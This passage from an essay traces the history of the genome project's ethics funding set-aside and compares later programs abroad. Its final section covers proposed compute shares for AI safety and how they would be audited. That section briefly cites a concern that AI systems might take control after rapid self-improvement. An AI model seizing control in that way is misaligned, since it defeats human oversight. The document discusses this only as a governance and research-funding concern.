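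The best evidence for Juengst's case is what some grantees wrote, and he gave four examples. Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist, began by studying whether the HGP would damage molecular biology's tradition of small, independent laboratories, and later wrote about how the project set its priorities, including those of the ELSI program. Dorothy Nelkin, in her work on genetics in the popular media, critically examined the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work. Lily Kay, a historian, traced the idea of DNA as information back to the postwar theory of communication, and used this history to criticize the assumptions behind genome research. Sahotra Sarkar, a philosopher, used the HGP as the central case in a study of genetic reductionism, the attempt to explain health and disease mainly by genes. He and Alfred Tauber published an article in 1992 asking whether "blind reductionism"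 had gone too far.

After a meeting to review applications, a geneticist told Juengst that he had never seen another federal science program that "feeds the dogs that bite it". Juengst thought such criticism could seriously harm the HGP, because elected politicians set its budget each year. He recalled the network of genetic services that Congress had set up in the 1970s, which gradually lost its funding after mass carrier screening brought it bad press. He wrote that if enough ELSI scholars argued persuasively that this was the wrong time for the HGP, they could derail it.

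Nothing like that happened, and the examples suggest why it was unlikely. The four scholars criticized the project's language, assumptions and management in books and academic journals. As Juengst describes their work, none of them was campaigning to stop the HGP or cut its budget. Juengst had also run the grants himself, so he had good reason to pick the boldest cases. Still, his examples are enough to refute the claim that the money bought silence, because they show that the program paid people who attacked the thinking behind the HGP, and Juengst was pleased to publicize this.

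### The advisers' weaker position

The Working Group had none of the grantees' protections. Federal rules treat working groups as temporary, and Hanna explains that only Wexler, the group's chair, belonged to the genome center's official advisory committee. The other six early members were technical consultants whom the center's director could dismiss at any time. According to Juengst, the group did not legally exist between meetings, and the law on advisory committees treated each meeting as a new group. A formal charter would have given the group more authority, but Hanna thought it might also have undermined the group's independence by creating a commission under the genome project.

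When Wexler's five-year term ended in 1995, Lori Andrews, a law professor, won election to succeed her. Her curriculum vitae (Andrews, 2025) lists a 1987 book on the law of medical genetics, and she had co-edited *Assessing Genetic Risks*, the 1994 study that the NIH and the DOE paid for.

By then the group's relations with the center were already strained. Collins was much more involved in the ELSI program than Watson had been, and wanted it to concentrate on the medical use of genetics. *A Conjunctural Analysis of the Origins of ‘Embedded ELSI’* (Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports Andrews's recollection that in one funding cycle all but one of the grants went to studies of two genes that Collins's own laboratory was working on. But the call for studies of cancer testing would have produced a similar concentration, and outside reviewers later judged that research to be among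 the program's best. Collins may have been steering money toward his own interests or toward the tests that patients were about to be offered, and quite possibly both.

Genome scientists complained that the Working Group was "losing touch with genome science", and some lobbied to add more scientists to it. Collins enlarged the group to include geneticists, clinicians and laypeople.

### The dispute of 1996

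The dispute that ended the Working Group began over behavioral genetics, the study of how genes influence traits such as intelligence and aggression. In 1994 Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve*, which discussed racial differences in IQ scores and treated genes as a likely part of the explanation. The Working Group wanted to quickly publish a statement on the book's errors and to fund work on the social implications of behavioral genetics, including an anthology.

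Karabin and colleagues write that Collins and his staff delayed the statement and vetoed the anthology, arguing that the HGP had nothing to do with race or behavioral genetics. They also write that the center limited the group's budget and number of meetings. Much of this account rests on the memoirs of Andrews and Beckwith, both members of the group, so it mainly gives the group's side.

Collins's argument was true in the narrow sense that the HGP didn't need a theory of intelligence to map and sequence DNA. But the ELSI program existed because of what other people might do with the results, and the history of eugenics was one of its original topics. It is hard to see why insurance was within the program's scope if the abuse of genetics to rank races was not.

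Andrews also objected when Collins added a genome scientist to the group as a voting member without a nomination or a vote by the existing members. She said that Collins had "begun to stack" the group. The rules allowed the appointment, since the members served at his pleasure. Andrews was defending the group's practice of governing itself, which had no legal basis.

She resigned in February 1996, citing the center's interference in the group's budget and its public positions. Collins denied that he had kept the group from expressing its opinions, but conceded "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission", as Dolan and colleagues quote him. Troy Duster, who took over temporarily, urged that the group become autonomous from the center and also complained that the social consequences received too little money.

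Two of the recorded interventions, the canceled conference and the vetoed anthology, concerned the genetics of behavior. Politicians had worried about the conference, while the genome center apparently worried about the anthology. But both were about the subject most likely to remind the public of eugenics, which made it the most embarrassing subject for the project and one of the most important for its critics. The NIH's ELSI program did later pay for a small number of projects on behavioral genetics, including one by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, to help the public discuss it.

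### The evaluation committee

On April 30, 1996, less than three months after Andrews resigned, Collins and Ari Patrinos, his counterpart at the DOE, appointed a committee to evaluate the Working Group. Mark Rothstein, a lawyer at the University of Houston, and Anne Spence of the University of California, Irvine, chaired it. The committee interviewed past and present officials and members of the group, invited written comments and held a public forum. Bettie Graham of the genome center was its executive secretary, but the committee members did the interviewing, deliberating and drafting themselves.

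Their report was unanimous, according to Human Genome News' *ELSI Report Now on HGMIS Web Site* (1996). It found that the Working Group's charge was so broad that participants were unsure what its main job was. The group had taken up large policy questions but had given less advice on the grants than it might have. NHGRI's published text also describes "serious concerns" about the group's lack of resources and independence, its conflicts with the center's own policy staff, and the center's failure to share essential information.

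The committee's report recorded that people had raised Andrews's concern about autonomy. On whether the staff had kept information from the group, the committee found strong differences of opinion and said it did not need to settle them. Karabin and colleagues therefore go a little too far in saying that the report corroborated Andrews's concern.

It made three recommendations:

- A smaller ELSI Research Evaluation Committee should replace the Working Group. It would have no more than 12 members, chosen for their expertise and not as representatives of particular groups, and would meet about three times a year to review the grants and identify new questions. It would need only one member of staff, because it would not make policy.
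- The NIH's director should consider a regular process for the institutes to share information on ELSI questions, so that they would not adopt conflicting standards for research.
- The health secretary should charter an Advisory Committee on Genetics and Public Policy in the secretary's own office, to take over the policy work.

The committee wanted the grants to stay inside the genome project. The scientists had a narrow task and a tight schedule, while the ELSI research covered much of medicine and society, but the committee thought keeping them together would ensure "a realistic connection" between the two. It wanted to move the policy work to the secretary's office, further from the institutions under discussion. It thought that office offered the most independence available inside the government, but admitted that a federal agency might never be able to house a fully independent critique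 of federally funded research.

The chairs sent the report to Collins and Patrinos on December 12. NHGRI's *Report of the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* (1996), the official notice, says that the two agencies' advisory committees would decide how to act on it. In February 1997 the NIH's council endorsed all three recommendations. The remaining members of the Working Group resigned because they expected the change, and its advisory and policy work was over by the end of that year.

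### Silenced or replaced

The sequence of events supports the view that the genome center got rid of an inconvenient critic. The group's chair accused the director of interference, the director helped appoint the group's reviewers, and within a year or so the group was gone. Andrews thought the review might have been an investigation into her resignation. A participant told Karabin and colleagues that the center's leaders wanted "complete control of the legislative agenda" and "basically managed to kill the working group".

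Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who ran the ELSI program, describe the evaluation as part of the HGP's routine five-year planning. This is not very convincing. The committee gave four reasons for the timing of its work, including the faster pace of the science and the spread of genetics to other parts of the NIH, but a planning cycle was not one of them. Another group, appointed in July 1997, helped plan the ELSI work for the HGP's next five years.

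Some evidence supports the other reading, that the group's policy work moved to better places. The committee's remedy was a policy body with more independence from the genome center. Before the dispute, Hanna and a House committee had argued that the group was too small and too low in the government to make policy. Juengst, whose essay went to press before Andrews resigned, thought it a mistake to turn the group into a commission. People with no stake in the quarrel could reasonably have reached the same conclusion.

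The successors tell in both directions. The table shows the main ones, with details from Dolan and colleagues and, for the first, from NHGRI.

| Body | Years | Advised | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group | 1997–2000 | The NIH and DOE advisory councils | Review the grants and help write the 1998–2003 plan |
| ELSI Research Advisors | 2000–2012 | NHGRI's council | Advise on grants and plan for the period after sequencing |
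| Genomics and Society Working Group | 2012 to present | NHGRI's council | Advise on priorities |
| Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetic Testing | From 1998 | The health secretary | Advise on policy for genetic tests |
| Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetics, Health, and Society | Until 2011 | The health secretary | Advise on policy for genetic technology in general |

The bodies inside the institute were plainly weaker. They reviewed grants and suggested priorities to the council, but did not issue their own positions on insurance or employment. The secretary's two committees took over the policy work. The first existed partly because the Working Group's task force on genetic testing had asked for such a committee, but the secretary did not charter it until a year and a half after the evaluation. The second sat within the NIH's Office of Science Policy, closer to the researchers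 than the evaluation committee had wanted. Dolan and colleagues name no later body with the same task. They also count the National Bioethics Advisory Commission among the bodies that took over the Working Group's functions, but that commission dates from 1996 and can hardly have resulted from a report delivered that December.

Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins meant to curtail the Working Group's independence, but his motive matters less than the effect of the change. The group was unusual because it had a say in the program's research priorities and could also take public positions the genome center disliked. Neither the internal advisers nor the secretary's committees had both powers. The policy work did move to a higher level, as the committee recommended, but the people who stayed closest to the project could no longer take public positions of their own.

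### Watson's alleged remark

Andrews later gave another explanation for the group's weakness. In her 1999 book *The Clone Age*, she wrote that she had heard Watson describe at a genetics policy meeting how he had set up the group. By her account, he said he had wanted people who would "talk and talk and never get anything done", and who would get it wrong if they did do something. He also said he had wanted Shirley Temple Black, the former child film star and diplomat, to head it.

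Andrews published her account of the remark after resigning in protest. It fits some of Watson's other statements. In 1979 he blamed the fuss over recombinant DNA on "misguided egalitarianism". Karabin and colleagues also cite a writer who heard him say, with a smile, that he had set the ethics money aside to "preempt the critics".

Watson's conduct fits the remark much less well. He insisted on Beckwith, a skeptic who was unlikely to keep quiet, and Juengst writes that Watson urged the group to become "proactive" on policy in 1990. Wexler was not the ineffective chair he supposedly wanted, since the group produced the insurance report and took on the employment commission under her. If Watson did make the remark, he was probably exaggerating for effect, as he often did. It is weak evidence of a plan, though it would not have reassured anyone who already thought the program was a public relations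 exercise.

### Ethics researchers inside genome studies

After the Working Group closed, NHGRI gradually adopted another way of connecting ethics with the science, known as embedded ELSI, in which ELSI researchers join the teams of large genome studies. An embedded researcher follows the study's protocol and recruits from its participants, so she can see problems as they arise. But the study's designers may already have decided what she will ask.

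Karabin and colleagues date this model to the hemochromatosis study that began in 2000. Scientists had found a gene linked to the disorder in 1996, and its treatment was fairly simple and effective, so enthusiasts saw it as the ideal case for screening a whole population. But the panel at the 1997 workshop on the subject unanimously thought screening was premature, because nobody knew how common the disorder was or how often the mutations led to illness, and because insurers and employers might use the results against people.

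The NIH then asked for proposals to study the question in ordinary medical practice, and its 1998 call described the ethics component in unusual detail. The ELSI researchers were to use questionnaires at fixed points in the clinical study to ask how acceptable people found the screening, whether they experienced discrimination or stigma, and how the results affected them and their families. Because they surveyed only people who took part in the screening, they learned nothing about those who refused it.

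Participants mostly found the hemochromatosis screening acceptable and reported no discrimination. Karabin and colleagues object that the ELSI researchers had no way to question whether screening, or the study itself, should go ahead. They contrast the study, in which ethical questions were one aim among many, with the earlier cystic fibrosis studies, which also linked ethical questions to testing at several sites but existed mainly to answer those questions.

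The outcome complicates their argument. Medical advisory bodies, including the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, recommended against screening the general population. The evidence on its medical benefits and risks was inconclusive, and concerns remained about cost, insurance, race and the psychological effects of results. So the study did not serve to promote screening. But the survey results alone favored screening, and the doubts about discrimination came from the 1997 workshop, whose members were free to consider whether screening was a good idea at all. The embedded research worked best as a supplement to that earlier, broader discussion.

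Boyer and McEwen use the HapMap and the medical sequencing consortium that NHGRI formed in 2011 to argue for embedding ELSI researchers in genomics projects. The consortium's clinics gave these researchers a "natural laboratory" where they could record how patients reacted to unexpected findings as they received them, which surveys about hypothetical results cannot do. The consortium also included lawyers and ethicists who worked more independently, and Boyer and McEwen credit this mixture with recommendations that were legally and ethically sound and based on evidence. Working together also built trust between the two professions.

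The HapMap also shows that researchers inside a project can change it. Its scientists accepted community consultations that slowed them down, on the advice of people whose earlier studies the ELSI program had funded for other purposes. Those advisers brought their own questions and findings, whereas the hemochromatosis researchers received a list of questions from the people who designed the study. This difference probably matters more to independence than whether a researcher works inside the project.

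Boyer and McEwen mention critics' fear that embedding turns ELSI researchers into "handmaidens of the science". They also ask, without answering, whether ELSI research can be truly independent when the institute that funds the science also funds the program. Karabin and colleagues quote Simon Outram and others, who say embedded researchers are in a "peculiar and uncomfortable position" because NHGRI wants them both to help bring genomics into medicine and to anticipate the harm it might do.

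ELSI studies inside larger genome projects take up less of the set-aside than readers might expect from the debate over them. In 2023 they received about 3 percent of the program's money, though genome studies may pay for more out of their own budgets. Karabin and colleagues also acknowledge that the 1997 changes helped by freeing the ELSI program from the research interests of any one genome scientist.

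Sandra Soo-Jin Lee and Mildred Cho helped write both the 2024 critique and the 2022 history, the latter with Dolan. All three drew part of their salaries from the NIH's ELSI program, and the history left readers to judge what had happened to the Working Group. The 2024 article, which is in the National Science Foundation's repository for research it has supported, argues outright that the genome center was trying to contain the program. The change of funder may explain the difference, but the two articles also have different lead authors, and the later one drew on new interviews. The 2022 history was also fairly blunt about the NIH, saying that few of the Working Group's successors were truly independent of the agency's priorities.

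An embedded researcher's position also depends on the officials who write each call for proposals. When NHGRI renewed its sequencing consortium in 2017, the call required applicants to consult patients and others with an interest in the research, but no longer required a component on ethical, legal and social questions.

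## Programs that copied the share

From the 1990s, other countries attached programs like the American one to their own genome research, but few copied the fixed percentage. Dolan and colleagues give a budget share only for the Netherlands and Norway in their list of programs abroad. Canada instead required each large project to include social research, the United Kingdom paid for it through a social-science funder, and the European Union made it a theme of its research budget. Comparing these programs gives a rough test of what the fixed share achieved and whether it matters who controls the money.

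### The Netherlands

The Dutch arrangement was the closest copy. In 2001 the government allocated €189 million to genomics research and earmarked 4 percent, about €7.6 million, for work on its ethical, social, economic, psychological and legal aspects. It also set up an independent body, the Netherlands Genomics Initiative, to run the new research centers. By 2004 the initiative was giving 5 percent of its budget to social research. According to the Centre for Society and the Life Sciences' *Harvesting Results Preparing for the Future* (2013), the initiative invested €560 million over more than a decade, so the share for social research came to roughly €28 million.

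At first, some of the money went through the Dutch Research Council, which funds all fields of scholarship and invited researchers to propose their own projects. The rest went to a new Centre for Society and Genomics in Nijmegen, directed by the philosopher Hub Zwart and later renamed the Centre for Society and the Life Sciences. The centre had a budget of €8 million for 2004 to 2008, and it ran 20 research projects as well as conferences and public education (Nelis, in *Genomics & Society*).

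The government then committed €271 million to a second phase of the initiative, as reported in MedNous' *Dutch government renews funding for genomics initiative*. The initiative put all its social research in this phase under the Nijmegen center, which from 2008 ran about 50 projects with the genomics centers as partners. Scholars could no longer seek the initiative's funding through a council with no particular stake in genomics. The center's mission was to "analyse, assess and improve" the prospects for embedding genomics in society, which presupposes that genomics should be embedded.

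Some of the center's researchers were critical nonetheless. Pieter Lemmens and Bart Gremmen attacked privatized, corporate-led agriculture for destroying the care that farming depends on. Meggie Pijnappel and Zwart studied the funding of alternatives to animal experiments and concluded that it had turned a conflict of values into a search for technical solutions, and that the number of experiments had not fallen significantly. Like the American critics whom the NIH paid, these researchers questioned the assumptions behind the research but did not ask whether the genomics initiative deserved its budget.

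In 2011 a committee reviewing the whole initiative called the center's approach "a best practice for other research programmes and organisations". It attributed much of the success to the center's researchers having desks in or near the genomics laboratories. It added that collaboration had taken time and "critical mass". The center chose which passage of the review to reprint, so the committee may also have had criticisms.

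The program ended in 2013, and its researchers agreed to continue as a network. The share had protected social research from competition with laboratory science while the genomics funding lasted.

### Norway

The Research Council of Norway, the country's general research funder, began with separate programs for ELSA, the European name for the field. The first ran from 2002 to 2007 and concentrated on functional genomics, the study of what genes do. The second ran from 2008 to 2014 and dealt with nanotechnology and new materials. According to Dolan and colleagues, the council's later biotechnology and nanotechnology programs, BIOTEK2021 and NANO2021, each allocated 2 to 5 percent of their funding to ELSA research.

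Norway calculates the share from the budget of a program for one technology, so the practice could spread from genetics to materials research without a new law. But the highest usual share is two and a half times the lowest. A Norwegian program could spend 2 percent on ELSA and still be within normal practice, while NHGRI would need an exemption. The council also funds the social sciences and humanities, so its regular grantees, unlike NHGRI's, include colleagues of the ELSA scholars. This probably makes the council a less partial judge of their work.

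### Canada's required component

Canada's first genome program had a section on medical, ethical, legal and social issues from 1992 to 1997. Its successor, Genome Canada, is a nonprofit that the federal government has funded since 2000, committing C$1.5 billion by 2018. Genome Canada calls its social research GE3LS, for genomics and its ethical, environmental, economic, legal and social aspects. The list is longer than the American one partly because Genome Canada also supports work on farming, forestry, fisheries and mining.

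Genome Canada requires each large applied project to include a GE3LS component with its own leader, according to *The expanding global genomics landscape* (Howley, Haas and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares seven national genomics programs and states a budget share only for the American one. Genome Canada's *Guidelines for Funding* (2026) leaves the details of GE3LS funding to each call for proposals. The requirement therefore guarantees some social research in each of these projects, but apparently not a set amount.

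It also limits what that person can ask. According to Genome Canada's *Genomics in society*, the GE3LS questions in integrated projects "must be aligned with, and complementary to, the overall project goals". An American scholar with her own grant could criticize the thinking behind the HGP, but a Canadian scholar on a project team has to find a question that serves the project.

In 2014, fourteen years after the program began, federal evaluators told Genome Canada to fill "information gaps on the effectiveness and weaknesses" of integrated GE3LS research, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of Genome Canada* (2020). Genome Canada appointed an expert panel under Eric Meslin, the president of the Council of Canadian Academies. Meslin said in Genome Canada's *GE3LS Talk with Dr. Eric Meslin* that the model still had much to recommend it, but that "simply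 putting a GE3LS researcher into the lab is not especially impactful". The panel wanted Genome Canada to make collaboration easier, train more people and provide national leadership.

The evaluators and the panel both asked whether GE3LS research helped turn genomics into applications. By that standard, a social scientist would fail if she persuaded her team to abandon a harmful product.

Genome Canada responded partly by paying for separate projects again. Genome BC (2020), its regional partner in British Columbia, describes three of them worth C$5.8 million in total. Genome Canada paid C$2.6 million, and provincial governments, companies, nonprofit groups and others paid the rest. The regional centers have to find this outside money and choose which applications go forward. A study that no government or company wanted could therefore go unfunded without any reviewer rejecting it.

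The 2020 evaluation was more favorable. In its survey, 81 percent of researchers said that Genome Canada had a significant impact on making GE3LS research possible. However, the survey went to people on projects Genome Canada had funded, and only 31 percent replied. Board members also said that federal funding agreements of two or three years made it hard to keep long-term partners. A fixed share would not have solved that problem, because the overall budget was insecure.

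### From ELSA to responsible research and innovation

The European Union began funding ELSA research in 1994 under its Fourth Framework Programme, one of its multi-year science budgets. The "A" stands for "aspects" and replaced the "implications" of the American ELSI. Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij (2014), in *Adapt or perish?*, write that funding agencies coined the label before there was a body of research to describe. They think the new label helped scholars avoid the criticism that ELSI research was too supportive of genomics. From 2005 to 2010 the Dutch Research Council coordinated the ELSA work of eight national funding agencies, and during that time researchers began applying the approach to nanotechnology, computing and brain science.

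In Horizon 2020, its research budget from 2014 to 2020, the Union changed the label again, to "responsible research and innovation" (RRI). It made RRI a theme for all fields and gave a program called Science with and for Society the job of promoting it. RRI covered public engagement, open access to results, gender, ethics and science education. René von Schomberg, one of its main advocates, defined it as a process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to each other, so that the innovation and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

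RRI was more ambitious than ELSI in one respect. One definition of RRI, by Jeroen van den Hoven and colleagues, requires that research be able to change direction when people contest it on ethical grounds or when it fails to meet society's needs. ELSI had no power to redirect the HGP.

Zwart and colleagues argue that ELSA researchers had already tried to anticipate problems and involve the public before RRI. In their view, RRI's new element was its emphasis on jobs, competitiveness and cooperation with industry, which might lead researchers to adopt the aims of the people they study. They base this on the language of official and scholarly texts, and say they did not examine how ELSA or RRI projects worked in practice. Zwart also had a stake in RRI, since his center offered its expertise to help promote it in a 2013 report. In the same report, the center's staff worried that there would be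 questions "we are no longer supposed to" ask.

RRI affected funding mainly by spreading responsibility across many researchers and several aims. Ethics became one of five headings, so a scholar of genetic testing had to compete for support with projects on open access and school science. A duty that applies to everyone may reach more laboratories than a small grant program can, but it leaves no one with a dedicated budget to defend.

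### A separate funder in Britain

The Economic and Social Research Council, Britain's funder of social science, funded a Genomics Network from 2002 to 2012 that studied the economic and social implications of genomic science. The network consisted of three research centers, Cesagen, Innogen and Egenis, and a Genomics Forum.

This arrangement removed the conflict that broke up the American ELSI Working Group, because no genome agency controlled the centers' budget or could veto their publications. But a social-science council has many other subjects to fund and no obligation to keep funding this one. Its support for the network lasted ten years, about as long as the Dutch program.

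### Nanotechnology and the brain

The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 required research on ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. It also required nanotechnology research centers to address these concerns. Congress had fixed the genome institute's share at 5 percent ten years earlier, but the 2003 act did not set an amount that agencies had to spend. *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, an article on the ethics program of another large research effort, lists the National Nanotechnology Initiative among the projects that followed the standard set by ELSI.

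The BRAIN Initiative, a federal brain research program that began in 2013, supports work on neuroethics, the ethics of studying and altering the brain. NHGRI says its minimum budget share for ethics research is unique within the NIH. If so, the BRAIN Initiative has no such minimum.

People designing new programs still borrow the 5 percent figure. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* proposes that 5 percent of funding for geoengineering research, which studies deliberate changes to the climate, should go to ethical, legal and social work. The proposal requires this work to be independent, and cites the philosopher Philip Kitcher's complaint that a program housed inside the HGP could not be. It also takes the 5 percent from the total budget, so the share would be larger than the American one it imitates.

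### What the differences can explain

| Program | Share | Base | Who controlled the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2001 | 4% | €189 million for genomics | Dutch government |
| Netherlands, 2004–2013 | 5% | Budget of the genomics initiative | The initiative, partly through the research council until 2008 |
| Norway, later programs | 2–5% | Budget of each technology program | General research council |
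| Canada, from 2000 | Required component, no stated percentage | Each large project | Genome Canada and its regional centers |
| European Union, from 1994 | A funding label, then a general theme | Research budget | European Union |
| United Kingdom, 2002–2012 | No share of a genome budget | – | Social-science council |
| US nanotechnology, from 2003 | None in the act | – | Federal science agencies |
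| US BRAIN Initiative | No legal floor | – | NIH and other agencies |

The evidence is clearest on how long programs last. The Dutch and DOE programs both had a fixed share and still ended, while the NIH program, which continues, has both a legal minimum and a permanent institute to apply it to. A fixed share alone evidently doesn't keep a program going, though this conclusion rests on only three cases, whose dates are not in dispute.

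A fixed share should also be easier to check than a required component, since anyone with the accounts can work out whether a funder has spent 5 percent. Meslin praised GE3LS research for being more than "a nice logo to add to the letterhead", and a rule that only requires a component does little to keep the research from being just a logo. It is less clear whether a share leads to better research. The Dutch committee mentioned critical mass, which steady money helps to build, but a generous grant without a percentage could also have built it.

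The Dutch committee and the Canadian panel seem to disagree about the value of working closely with scientists. The Dutch committee credited having desks near the laboratory, but the Canadian panel doubted that a place in the laboratory does much. The most likely explanation is that the Dutch researchers belonged to a national center with its own research agenda, while many of the Canadians were assigned individually to projects whose goals they had to serve. The hemochromatosis researchers in the United States were in a similar position to the Canadians. However, the two reviews used different standards in different countries, so this explanation is a guess.

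The comparison between science funders and separate bodies is even weaker. Britain's network had a separate funder and the Dutch center did not, but they also differed in size and purpose, and both lasted about a decade. European policy suggests that moving the money away from a genome agency replaces one interest with another. The European Union had no genome project of its own to protect, but according to Zwart and colleagues, its funding came to favor research that helped industry.

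Influence on policy also does not seem to depend on a fixed budget share. In Singapore, a working group on regulation and ethics worked with the health ministry and the life insurers' association, which led to a moratorium on genetic testing and insurance. Danish law protects the data in the national genome center from use in insurance or pension cases. Howley and colleagues report both. Several of them work for the programs they describe, but the rules are public and others can check them. The American act of 2008 left out life insurance even though the American program had a fixed share. Singapore and Denmark are small countries whose governments are closely involved in their genomics programs, and that probably made more difference than any budget rule.

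## AI safety shares and the use of the genome precedent

The programs modeled on the American one mostly set aside a percentage of a research budget. Proposals for AI more often set aside a percentage of compute, which is time on the specialized chips that companies use to train models, run experiments and answer customers' requests. Safety researchers need compute to study large models, and it is scarce, so a share of it can be more useful to them than money. But the same percentage can mean very different amounts, depending on whether a company applies it to all its compute, to the part it uses for research, or to what it had on a certain date.

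### One-third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton helped to invent the methods behind current AI. The share is calculated from research and development budgets, which exclude what a company spends on serving customers. For a public funder, this budget resembles the grant budget from which NHGRI takes its 5 percent.

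The paper describes one-third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. The two amounts would be comparable only if about another third went to research of neither kind. If all the rest went to capabilities, safety and ethics would get half as much as capabilities. The paper estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. This is good evidence of neglect, but it does not imply that the share should be one-third, which remains a recommendation.

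### OpenAI's pledge

According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised in July 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment over four years. This research tries to get AI systems that are far more capable than people to pursue the aims their developers intend.

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by 2023, so the pledge becomes a smaller share of the company's total as it adds more. AI companies have been adding compute very quickly. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been about 1.25 percent of the total by 2027. The genome institute, by contrast, recalculates its 5 percent every year.

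The pledge was meant to run for four years, until mid-2027, but it failed within one. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team set up to do the work, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised 20 percent. Outsiders could not properly check whether OpenAI kept the pledge, because the company did not publish how much compute it had secured or how much the team used.

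### Anthropic's figure

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the share of its AI research compute that went to safety work, but has not promised a set share. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how they divide their compute, how much of their research AI does, and how well people oversee that work. Anthropic's safety share was about 6 percent in a sample week in July, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

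The figure excludes the compute that serves customers, so safety's share of all compute is smaller. In Gan's model of an AI company, half of all compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. With that split, 6 percent of research compute would be about 3.3 percent of the total.

Press accounts have already been unclear about what the safety percentages are shares of. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6 to 12 percent of the company's "computing resources", depending on the type of research, went to "safety monitoring". A reader could take that as a share of all Anthropic's computing. Monitoring is also only one kind of safety work. Many accounts of the genome set-aside made a similar mistake about what its percentage was a share of.

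Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. It also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so the percentage does not measure its whole safety effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The caution is reasonable, but it also suits a company with a low figure. Knowing the share of staff or money devoted to safety would help show how much the caution matters.

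### Minimums and caps proposed in 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggested that the United States could pass a law requiring leading AI companies to use at least 25 percent of their compute for safety research done in the open and at least 70 percent for serving customers (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Both numbers were examples. The two minimums would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, including work on more powerful models.

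The proposal is therefore mainly a way to slow AI development, which its supporters call pacing. The government would also measure the capabilities of the companies' models and adjust the minimums accordingly. Lifland and his co-authors regard compute minimums as an imperfect proxy for reducing risk. They would prefer a limit on the risk itself, such as a 1 percent chance per month of an existential catastrophe, enforced by outside assessors. They concede that such a limit would take longer to prepare and be harder to run well.

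By November the group had moved to a cap on capability research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

A cap on capability research does not set how much safety research should receive. In their illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute, and its safety and other non-capability research rises from 4 to 11 percent. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent. This suits people who mainly want to gain time by slowing capability research, but someone who wants more safety research would still need a minimum share for it.

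ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a share that depends on how capable AI has become. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests. The strongest public model stood at 169 by ptd's figure, and companies would have to commit 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time models reached 205, then more as they improved further. ptd concedes that 25 percent is not enough and defends it as a demand companies might accept, which could set a precedent for stricter ones.

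Tying the share to capability addresses one weakness of the genome set-aside, which stayed at about 5 percent however many genetic tests came into use. But the proposed figure comes from a comparison with nuclear plants, where safety accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs, according to ptd. That money pays for known protections in a particular plant, whereas AI companies would be funding research that may not work, so the plants' costs are a weak guide to how much the companies should spend.

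| Proposal or figure | Share | Base | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' call, 2023 | At least one-third, for safety and ethics | AI research budgets of large companies and public funders | Recommendation |
| OpenAI pledge, July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by that date, over four years | Team dissolved in May 2024 |
| Anthropic figure, July 2026 | About 6% | Compute used for AI research in one week | Disclosure, with no commitment |
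| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | At least 25% for safety and 70% for customers | A company's compute | Example figures for a US law |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | At most 15% for capability research | A company's compute | Proposal |
| Forum post, November 2026 | 25% for safety, rising later | A company's compute | Proposal |

### Checking a share

Checking a share of compute is harder than checking a share of a grant budget, because a company would have to show what its chips were doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that regular compute reports, checked by outside auditors, should therefore come before almost any limit. Without them, a company could obey a rule on the chips it reported and break it on others.

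In the procedure Larsen and Dean describe, the company logs every job on its chips, sorts the jobs into capability and other work, adjusts for differences in chip quality, and publishes the totals for an auditor to check.

The hard step is classifying work as safety or capability research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can both reduce risk and improve the product. Larsen and Dean would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work, even if it also improved safety. Anthropic's rule is less strict, since it mentions only work that advances the two equally. The same company could therefore report different shares under the two rules without changing its research.

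In August, Lifland and his colleagues had tried to avoid the sorting. Under their plan, auditors would check that a company had published the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. Companies would have little reason to pass off capability research as safety work, since competitors could read it. But some safety work, such as testing whether a model can help build a weapon, could be dangerous to publish. The exceptions would presumably cover some of this work, and an auditor would still have to judge it.

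The genome program rarely had this difficulty, because nobody was likely to mistake a legal study of insurance for sequencing.

### An attempt to calculate the share

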